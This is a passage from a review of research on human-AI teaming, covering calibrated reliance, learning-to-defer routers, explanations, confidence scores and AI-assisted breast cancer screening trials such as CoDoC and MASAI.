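| Her team's score | 76.7 | 84 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 2 |
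| Discrimination loss | 13.3 | 4 |

The AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so the ideal reliance level here is 66.7%. By that measure alone, the random follower relies on the AI the right amount and the selective follower relies on it too much, yet the selective follower's team scores 7.3 points higher.

The split depends heavily on what a rational person could have known. If nothing about a question hints at which answer is right, the best strategy is to follow the AI every time and score 80. The random follower's loss is then only 3.3 points, all from following the AI too rarely. With real data, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score in two ways. First, they assume the right choice in every recorded case was knowable, which sets the standard too high. Second, they group similar cases and check whether the person or the AI tended to be right in each group, which sets it too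 low. They report that their main conclusions hold under both.

A reanalysis of three earlier experiments included one in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational person would have gained little by combining the AI's answers with their own. An experiment like that can't reveal much about whether people are good at using AI.

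The law-school admission questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment left much more room for improvement. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal, which fits the original explanation that they relied on it too much, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so trusting it slightly less would barely have helped participants unless they also learned which answers to doubt.

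## How should the work be divided between person and machine?

A person who can't tell which of an AI's answers to doubt may still be useful if she handles only the cases that she judges better than the AI does. Dividing the work this way depends less on her knowing when to trust the AI, but the designer needs a way to identify those cases.

### Four arrangements

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe three basic workflows. The AI can advise a person who decides, a rule can combine their separate judgments, or a router can send each case to one of them. Many workplaces use a fourth, in which the AI handles routine cases and a person reviews the exceptions.

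| Arrangement | Who decides | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | The person, on every case | Know each case well and tell good advice from bad |
| The person reviews exceptions | The AI, except on cases it flags | Grasp a flagged case quickly and remember that unflagged ones may be wrong |
| Deferral | One party per case | Judge the deferred cases without help |
| Combination | A rule | Judge every case independently |

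Dividing the work so that the machine advises and the person decides depends the most on well-calibrated trust. A radiologist who reads every scan alongside the software's grade has to follow correct grades more often than wrong ones, and she saves little time.

Reviewing only the cases that software flags saves time, but the reviewer must then trust its flags instead of its grades. If the software clears a scan that shows cancer, nobody looks at it. The radiologist won't learn how often this happens unless she also checks a sample of the cleared scans.

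In deferral, a router assigns each scan to either the AI or the clinician, so the clinician never has to decide whether to believe the AI about a particular one. The clinic has to trust the router instead, which it can test on past cases. Online platforms moderate content in roughly the same way, with software removing obviously prohibited posts and passing ambiguous ones to people.

Combination keeps the person fully involved, because she judges each case before seeing anything from the AI. Astronomers have used it to find supernovae, combining volunteers' classifications of images with a neural network's. But it saves no human time. Peng and colleagues also showed that no fixed rule for combining judgments is safe without data on how the person and the AI did on the same past cases.

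### How does deferral work?

A router compares the two parties' chances of being right on a case, given what the system can observe about it, *x*. It sends the case to the person when

$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) - P(\text{AI right} \mid x) > c(x)$$

Here *c* is the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of a mistake. If her time costs $10 and a mistake costs $200, *c* is 0.05, so she should get the case only if her chance of being right is more than 5 percentage points higher than the machine's.

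Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that this rule minimises mistakes when consulting the expert carries no penalty, and showed how to learn it from data. Their method needs past cases that record both the right answer and the expert's decision.

Mozannar and Sontag point out that training the AI separately from the router, which assigns each case to the AI or the expert, can waste the AI's limited capacity on cases the expert would handle anyway. The separate approach trains the AI on the right answers, trains a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compares the two. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the AI can only separate answers with a straight line. A line fitted to both groups probably separates the answers in neither. If the AI and router are trained together,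 the expert can take the larger group and the AI can fit the smaller one well.

They therefore train both at once, by treating "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total of 1 among all the answers and the option to defer. For a case whose right answer is *y*, training minimises

$$-\log q_y - m \log q_{defer}$$

where each *q* is the share that an option receives, and *m* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Training thus always rewards the model for favouring the right answer, and rewards it for deferring only where the expert was right.

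Suppose the AI's best estimate for a type of scan is a 70% chance of cancer, and the expert is right on 85% of such scans. The ideal shares are 0.70/1.85 = 0.38 for "cancer", 0.30/1.85 = 0.16 for "no cancer" and 0.85/1.85 = 0.46 for deferring. Deferring has the largest share, so the scan goes to the expert, as the rule requires when there is no penalty for using her time.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a clinic has 700 easy cases and 300 hard ones. The AI is right on 98% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones, while the person is right on 93% of the easy cases and 85% of the hard ones.

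| Arrangement | Right answers in 1,000 | Accuracy | Cases the person handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 686 + 210 = 896 | 89.6% | 0 |
| Person alone | 651 + 255 = 906 | 90.6% | 1,000 |
| Perfect routing | 686 + 255 = 941 | 94.1% | 300 |
| Routing that errs on a fifth of each type | 925 | 92.5% | 380 |
| Random routing, half to each | 901 | 90.1% | 500 |

Perfect routing sends every easy case to the AI and every hard case to the person. It makes 35 fewer mistakes than the person working alone, while leaving them less than a third of the work. Random routing averages the person's and the AI's scores, so the whole gain comes from sorting the cases correctly.

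The router doesn't have to be very accurate. Misrouting all the easy cases would lose 35 right answers, and misrouting all the hard ones would lose 45. If the router misroutes a share *e* of each type, the team gets 941 - 80*e* right, which beats the person alone as long as *e* is below about 44%.

Full automation can still be the better choice if her time is expensive. Giving her a hard case raises the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points. If her time on it costs more than 15% of what a mistake costs, the rule assigns every case to the AI, even though full automation produces the most mistakes of any arrangement in the table.

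### An early test in medicine

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) presents CoDoC, a deferral system that works with an existing diagnostic AI without changing it. CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence score, which runs from 0 (certain there is no disease) to 1 (certain there is).

CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians did better at each of the AI's confidence scores, given how the clinic weighs missed disease against false alarms. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they did better, which are usually in the middle of the range. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) write in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that a few hundred training cases are typically enough.

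The largest test of CoDoC used records of 25,856 women screened for breast cancer in England, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. With CoDoC, the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, with no loss in cancers detected. Human readings fell from 2.1 per woman to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the rounded percentages imply a reduction of about a fifth.

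CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, on whom the AI did worse, even though it was given no information about age. For these women, it recovered much of the accuracy that the AI alone would have lost, but it did not beat the human reader.

A second test used chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh and five commercial AI systems. Deferral improved three of the systems but not the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores and tune them on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, CoDoC barely improved on the AI alone. A rule that used more than a confidence score might have done better, but this is evidence that deferral helps little once an AI is much stronger than the people.

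All of these results come from simulations on historic data, unlike those of later trials of triage in breast screening. Dvijotham and colleagues assumed that clinicians would judge a deferred case as they had in the records, when no AI was involved.

### When should the AI decide, and when should it advise?

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment that tested deferral with people who knew about the AI. Participants could search the web while judging whether statements from Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities against statements with known answers.

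In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability for each one. The researchers used these judgments to measure how often people were right at each probability. When the AI gave 50%, it was no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, people did worse than they would have by following it. So the best policy was to let the AI decide statements in those two ranges and give people the rest.

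In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried five policies. The table adds the AI's score by itself.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without advice | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide and see only a low, middle or high probability | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
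| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% |

When people saw the AI's advice on every statement, they did better than they did alone but worse than the AI, which is augmentation without complementarity. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, the team scored 1.6 points above full automation, a statistically significant gain. Showing people the AI's advice on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Such a small effect makes sense because a probability near 50% gives people very little information.

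Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal rule for combining each person's stated probability with the AI's would have reached 75.3%. That is hardly better than the best policy, and the rule would have needed a person's judgment on every statement. In this task, at least, dividing the cases well was nearly as effective as the ideal combination of judgments.

People lost accuracy on statements the AI was confident about, mainly because they overrated their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study of radiologists by some of the same researchers found neglect of the AI but not overconfidence.

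The researchers also use the first-stage curve to estimate what would happen with a better AI, assuming people would respond to a given probability the same way. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they repeated the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web access.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every statement, with advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
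| Best division of the work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, the estimated gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. People would still judge about one statement in seven, but on most of those they would be only slightly more accurate than the AI. Each extra right answer would take roughly 35 human checks, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. Having people decide every statement with the newer model's advice would be worse than full automation.

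The participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on a typical statement, so professional fact-checkers might keep a larger share of the work. But the newer AI's score may understate its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of its apparent mistakes and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

### What if the person knows something the system can't see?

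In deferral, a router decides when to trust the AI, so the person doesn't have to. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router chooses optimally only if it can separate the cases the person handles better from the rest. The more specific the person's expertise, the finer the distinctions the router has to draw. A router that could draw all of them might capture so much of what the person knows that the team would no longer need her.

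Dividing cases between a doctor and an AI is harder when the doctor's advantage comes from information that the system assigning the cases doesn't have. Suppose 100 patients look alike in the data, and the AI is right about 80 of them. The doctor has treated 40 of the patients for years and is right about 95% of those, but only 65% of the other 60, so she is right about 38 + 39 = 77 overall. The system can't distinguish the two groups, so it sends all 100 patients to the AI, which is more accurate on average. If the AI is 80% accurate in both groups, giving the doctor the 40 she knows and the AI the other 60 would produce 38 + 48 = 86 right answers.

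Hidden information doesn't harm the routing if it never changes whether the person or the machine is better. If it does change that, Nalisnick and colleagues think combining the two judgments is more natural, because the doctor's answer reflects some of what she knows. They tested one way of combining judgments on pictures of skin lesions, with a second model standing in for the person. The combination did best with the best-calibrated AI when the second model used only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, which the AI didn't have. This wasn't true when both used the same picture, because the method counted the shared evidence twice.

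Combining the two judgments requires a person to judge every case again. A remedy that takes less work is sometimes possible, because the router only needs data on when the doctor has relevant knowledge, not on what she knows. In the example, recording which patients she has treated would be enough to reach 86.

The theorem assumes that both parties are calibrated, which is hard to check, and it doesn't show how much accuracy real routers lose. But it does show that a router is poorly placed to find the cases where a person knows something the machine doesn't, and that knowledge is among the best reasons to keep her involved.

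### What happens to people who get only the hard cases?

The worked example assumes that the person stays 85% accurate on hard cases once she no longer sees the easy ones. If her accuracy on hard cases fell to 75%, perfect routing would score 91.1% instead of 94.1%. If it fell below about 73%, the clinic would do better to give her every case.

One reason to expect a change is that routers alter the mix of cases people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer of two diagnoses made up about 3% of the training data. When the routers deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare ones.

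Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy pictures that a router had deferred as either smooth or not smooth. Some people saw an even mix of the two types and others a lopsided one. Those with a lopsided mix were less accurate on the *common* type, whichever type that was. This differs from the usual finding in visual search, such as airport screening, where people miss rare things. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers after a long run of the same one, as students do in multiple-choice tests. That explanation comes from exploratory analyses, and radiologists who know what mix to expect might not react this way.

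Telling people that the AI has deferred can change their decisions too. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, which may be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw wrong predictions from an AI.

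For another group, the system hid the wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". This recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Clinicians also more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment than they did without AI. Perhaps some took the message to mean that the condition was absent, although all had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so this router caught every wrong one. A real router would miss some, and clinicians would then also see misleading advice. These results undermine the assumption in simulations like CoDoC's that a person who receives a deferred case behaves as if there were no AI. A clinic should therefore measure its staff's accuracy on deferred cases once the router is running, and retrain the router on those decisions.

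### Changing the division over time

A person's accuracy also changes during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50. Most routers apply the same threshold all session, so they would have treated the last case like the first. The paper proposes a router that tracks how much work the person has done and models their accuracy as rising with practice, then falling with fatigue. Because each case makes the person more tired for later ones, the router has to plan ahead, and it may withhold a moderately hard case now so that the person is less tired for a harder one.

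Human factors researchers have studied changes in the division of work between people and machines for decades, mostly with vehicles and control rooms. The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system makes these changes, from adaptable automation, in which the operator does. An adaptive system might reassign a task at fixed intervals, after a critical event, or when the operator's performance or physiological signals suggest overload. It can also return work to people who have too little to do. In experiments, periods of manual work improved operators' engagement and helped them retain their skills.

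According to the National Academies, one experiment found that how much of a task was automated mainly affected people's awareness, while how long it stayed automated mainly affected their workload. Giving people regular turns at the controls may therefore keep them busy without making them much more aware of what the machine does between turns.

The few studies that compare the two kinds of control generally favour letting the operator choose. Operators who choose can prepare for the change, which fits Vogl and colleagues' finding that pilots understood the situation better after voluntary handovers. But an operator may be too busy to hand over a task when she most needs help.

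Some systems leave the person in control except in an emergency. On some US fighter aircraft, software takes over the controls only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies credit the software with saving several lives, but note that it may also make pilots complacent.

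## Which displays, prompts and training lead people to rely on AI at the right times?

When a person has the final say over an AI's answers, designers can try to help her follow the right ones and reject the wrong ones. A general warning not to trust the AI won't do this, because she would probably reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust. It sorts their methods partly by timing. Before use, people can get training or information about the machine's limits. During use, they can get displays, explanations, confidence scores or warnings, and afterwards they can get feedback. The survey also separates methods that adapt to the user from those that treat everyone alike, and information about how well a machine performs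 from information about how it works. It distinguishes warranted trust from unwarranted trust, such as the extra trust a humanlike avatar can create without improving the machine.

The results were mixed, and the usual way of measuring calibration makes them hard to interpret. Researchers most often compared people's trust in a reliable machine with their trust in an unreliable one, and counted higher trust in the reliable one as calibration. Someone who thinks a 60% reliable machine is right 85% of the time and a 90% reliable one 95% of the time would pass this test while overtrusting both. Wischnewski and colleagues also found no field studies and only two papers on medicine.

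### Transparent displays

A transparent display shows what a machine is doing now and what it will do next. Endsley argues in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* that such displays support situation awareness best, whereas explanations mostly cover past outputs and help people understand how the system works. The difference matters most under time pressure. The National Academies point out that people with a high workload generally can't absorb a long explanation. An air traffic controller with two aircraft converging needs to see where the software would send them, and can find out why later.

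*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a test of such a display with 48 people with air traffic control experience. Software recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, such as telling one of them to climb. Controllers' radar shows traffic from above, and half of the participants also got a side view that showed altitudes. After several blocks of perfect advice, the software recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought one aircraft too close to another. The side view improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the drop in performance at this first failure. Participants who had it also did better on SAGAT questions about the traffic.

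This result suggests that a display can reduce the lumberjack effect while keeping the benefits of automation. But the side view showed the airspace, not the software's reasoning, and participants may have caught the bad advice just because they could see the other aircraft. So the experiment is better evidence for giving people their own view of the task than for showing them how the software works.

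In an experiment cited by the National Academies, people followed more of an AI agent's good advice and less of its bad advice when they were told more about the agent. Mercado and colleagues gave people basic information about the agent, then added its reasoning, and then its uncertainty. Adding the reasoning increased correct use of the agent's advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding the uncertainty increased correct use by only 2% but correct rejection by another 14%.

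The National Academies also cite a review of 15 studies that found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems. In most of the studies they cite on workload, people did not report a higher workload with more transparent displays. An experiment with uncertainty displays did find an increase, as did Vogl and colleagues with army aviators. The studies displayed such different information that it is unclear which kind helps most. However, Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

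### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

Many early studies found that people did better when an AI explained its answers. In most of them, though, the AI was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* avoided this problem by using questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The experiment involved 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging book reviews, and answering law-school admission questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer for reviews, and a short written argument for the admission questions.

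On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence scores, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on any of the tasks. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, which may have taught them to be wary of it.

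Better explanations did not solve the problem. A researcher wrote or adapted the arguments for the admission questions, including a plausible one for each wrong answer, and a good argument for a wrong answer can easily lower accuracy. The researchers also tried adding an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less on those questions, but they still had to find a better answer themselves, and the teams' accuracy didn't improve significantly.

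These participants learned after every question whether they were right. Berger and colleagues found that teams given explanations did better in studies with such feedback, but in this study teams without explanations did just as well. Feedback may be necessary for people to learn from explanations, but it isn't always enough.

### When is an explanation worth checking?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. It gives the example of a maze, where finding a way through can take a long time, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the route crosses a wall. By contrast, if software predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that counted most, the judge learns more about the software but still can't check the prediction.

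Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. The team beat both the person alone and the AI alone in all five results where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also beat both. All 29 results fit the theory, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

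Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

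- **Difficulty of the task.** Seeing the route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, which had 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. People followed wrong answers less often when the AI drew the route on the maze.
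- **Reward.** People followed fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and a rough calculation shows why they might not check. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a check always leads to the right answer, checking is worth an average of 10 cents with the larger reward and 0.2 cents with the smaller. Participants in most of the studies earned about 20 cents a minute, so checking is worth up to 30 seconds of effort with the larger reward and less than a second with the smaller. Some overreliance may therefore be a sensible choice by people whose time is worth more than they would gain by checking.

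In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer. But software that can colour the route this way has already detected the error and could withhold the answer. If a person can check an answer quickly by a clear rule, a program may be able to check it too. Explanations like these help most when checking is easy for a person but hard to automate. A real AI can also give a wrong answer with no visible fault in the explanation, which never happened in these mazes.

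### Confidence scores

A confidence score is easy to display and read. In theory, people should follow the AI when it is confident and use their own judgement when it isn't. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with 72 people, who used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then decided whether to switch to the AI's. Some of them saw a confidence score, given as how often the AI was right on similar cases, such as "8 times out of 10".

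The AI's confidence scores calibrated participants' trust. Those who saw the scores switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched at about the same rate whatever its confidence. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it. But the scores did not make the final predictions more accurate.

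This makes sense, because people and the AI tended to find the same cases hard. The AI was right on 75% of cases and people on 65%, and people were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. Suppose an AI is right on 55% of the cases where it is unsure, and a person is right on 52% of them. Its low confidence score is accurate, but she would still do worse by using her own answers instead. When the AI was highly confident, people usually agreed with it already, so they had little to gain from trusting it more.

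Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from their AI. This made no significant difference to how well the scores worked, but hiding it lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83% on a standard test. The experiment also had just nine people in each of its eight conditions. It supports the idea that calibrated trust isn't enough unless the person and the AI know different things, but it doesn't show what would happen if the person knew something important that the AI didn't. A second experiment found no benefit from explanations, but only nine people saw them, which is very weak evidence.

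The score also has to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked that theirs matched how often the AI was right, while Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's scores before using them. The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues includes a study in which unreliable uncertainty cues led people to overtrust a system. It also reports that regularly updated reliability information calibrated trust better than a fixed figure, which matters for machines whose performance varies with conditions.

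### Prompts to think first

If people don't examine an AI's advice, a designer can make the advice harder to accept without thinking. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. One version made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

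When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people given a prompt followed it 48% of the time, versus 64% in the comparison group. This table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two rows, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| Questions | Person alone | Immediate advice | Advice with a prompt | AI alone |
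|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% | 75% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% | 0% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% | 100% |

The prompts helped a lot when the AI was wrong, but people also seem to have followed the AI less when it was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. Even with a prompt, people were right far less often on the cases the AI got wrong than they would have been working alone. Full automation would have been much more accurate than any of the groups. Prompts like these make more sense where following a wrong answer from the AI does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

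People in this experiment rated the versions with prompts as more complex, but they didn't rate them significantly lower for trust or for how much they would like to use them. The experiment therefore only partly supports the claim, for which researchers often cite it, that people dislike being made to think. That claim rests mainly on a correlation in which people who liked and trusted a version more also did worse when the AI was wrong. This could be because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its mistakes.

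Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether the prompts mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, and the evidence was mixed. Only these people improved significantly when the AI was wrong on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement. But people who enjoy such thinking less improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient to remove.

### Training people on the AI's weaknesses

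People could avoid some of this trade-off if they knew where to look for mistakes. A radiologist who knows that software often misreads surgical scars can closely check scans that show them and accept its other answers more readily. Lee and See call this quality of trust specificity.

*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants supervised a changing system with an AI's help. One group learned in which situations the AI could make errors. That group performed better, especially when the AI erred, and did not trust it less afterwards. Explaining specific weaknesses is more promising than giving a general warning.

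Training can also help with machines that act for themselves. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned what an automated car could and couldn't do. The training increased their trust in both a more capable car and a less capable one, but it also reduced accidents with the less capable car. If the researchers had measured only trust, they might have concluded that the training made people trust the less capable car too much.

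The main difficulty is finding the weaknesses. Developers can describe only the ones they know about, and an update may fix some and introduce others. The National Academies expect people to find it increasingly hard to keep an accurate understanding of AI that changes as it learns, so a clinic would have to repeat the training whenever its software changed substantially. Experience can correct some outdated information. In another study from the survey, people who received false figures for a machine's reliability soon disregarded them and relied on what they saw. But experience helps only when people find out whether the machine was right.

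### Warnings that respond to the user

Adaptive warnings appear only when someone seems to be relying on the machine too much or too little, whereas training reaches everyone in advance, including people who don't need it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people looked for potholes with an automated system's help. A cue appeared if they relied on the system when its accuracy was low, or worked by hand when its accuracy was high. People who got these cues did better than people who saw information about the system's performance all the time.

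A plausible reason is that people stop noticing information that is always on the screen. A cue that appears only when a mistake is likely is harder to ignore and doesn't interrupt them the rest of the time. The machine can also adapt its behaviour. In another experiment, a robot that cleared tables with a person estimated how much the person trusted it and used the estimate when choosing its actions, which improved the team's performance.

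To give useful warnings, a system must be able to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. A designer could instead use those estimates to send the likely errors straight to the person. A warning is preferable when the person may have information the system lacks, since it leaves the decision to her. But people's reliance on a system is an unreliable guide to how much they trust it. If someone handed over a task because she was busy, a warning would only add to her workload.

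### Do these results hold for language models?

Most of these experiments used systems that gave one short answer, so researchers could easily count how often people followed a wrong one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that overreliance is harder to measure and reduce with language models, because they hold conversations, write long answers and do many different tasks. A user might accept half of an answer, question the rest and get a revised version, which can't be captured by counting how often people switch to the AI's answer.

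Even so, the older findings seem to carry over. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, which confirms Bansal and colleagues' result. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since sources and contradictions both give the reader something to check. But contradictions may become a less useful clue as models improve, because better models are likely to make fewer obvious ones.

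*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also reports testing three other remedies with 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The remedies were a permanent disclaimer about relying on the model, highlighting of words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally didn't make people better at relying on the model only when it was right. Buçinca and colleagues' prompts had much the same problem. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a bad decision about whether to rely on the model, so a company that tests such a feature by asking users how sure they feel could wrongly conclude that it works.

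## What does the evidence from healthcare show?

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could select the scans that need a second reader. Unlike CoDoC's developers, who simulated deferral on old records, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

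### The MASAI trial

The software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each scan with a low or intermediate score, and two read each scan with a high score. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That works out at 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% that the researchers measured.

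| | Reading with AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women it clears. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers, so a rise in them would have been a serious argument against dropping the second reader.

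The researchers aimed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio between the two groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target. Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

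The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs some care. Sensitivity here is

$$\frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

which for the AI group is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. About two thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other, although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer. The extra cancers must be ones that would have come to light later, or never. Finding the first kind early may save lives, while finding the second kind leads to treatment that nobody needed, and sensitivity rises either way. Lund University reports that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones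 that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is encouraging. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

MASAI gives clinics very good evidence for having radiologists read scans with AI rather than having two radiologists read them without it. It doesn't show that radiologists with AI beat AI alone, because a radiologist read every scan in both groups. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from that of marking suspicious areas, because the AI did both.

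### How would the software have done alone?

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to answering this because it compared several ways of reading the same women's scans. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, AI and one radiologist together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), while AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

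Adding a radiologist to the AI appeared to raise the number of cancers found by about 6%, but this is weaker support for teams than it seems. If either reader can flag a scan, two readers will always flag at least as many as one, so they may also raise more false alarms. The AI also didn't work entirely alone, because the scans it flagged went to a consensus conference before any patient was recalled. The trial therefore suggests that AI can replace both first readers without finding noticeably fewer cancers, but not that it can run a screening programme alone.

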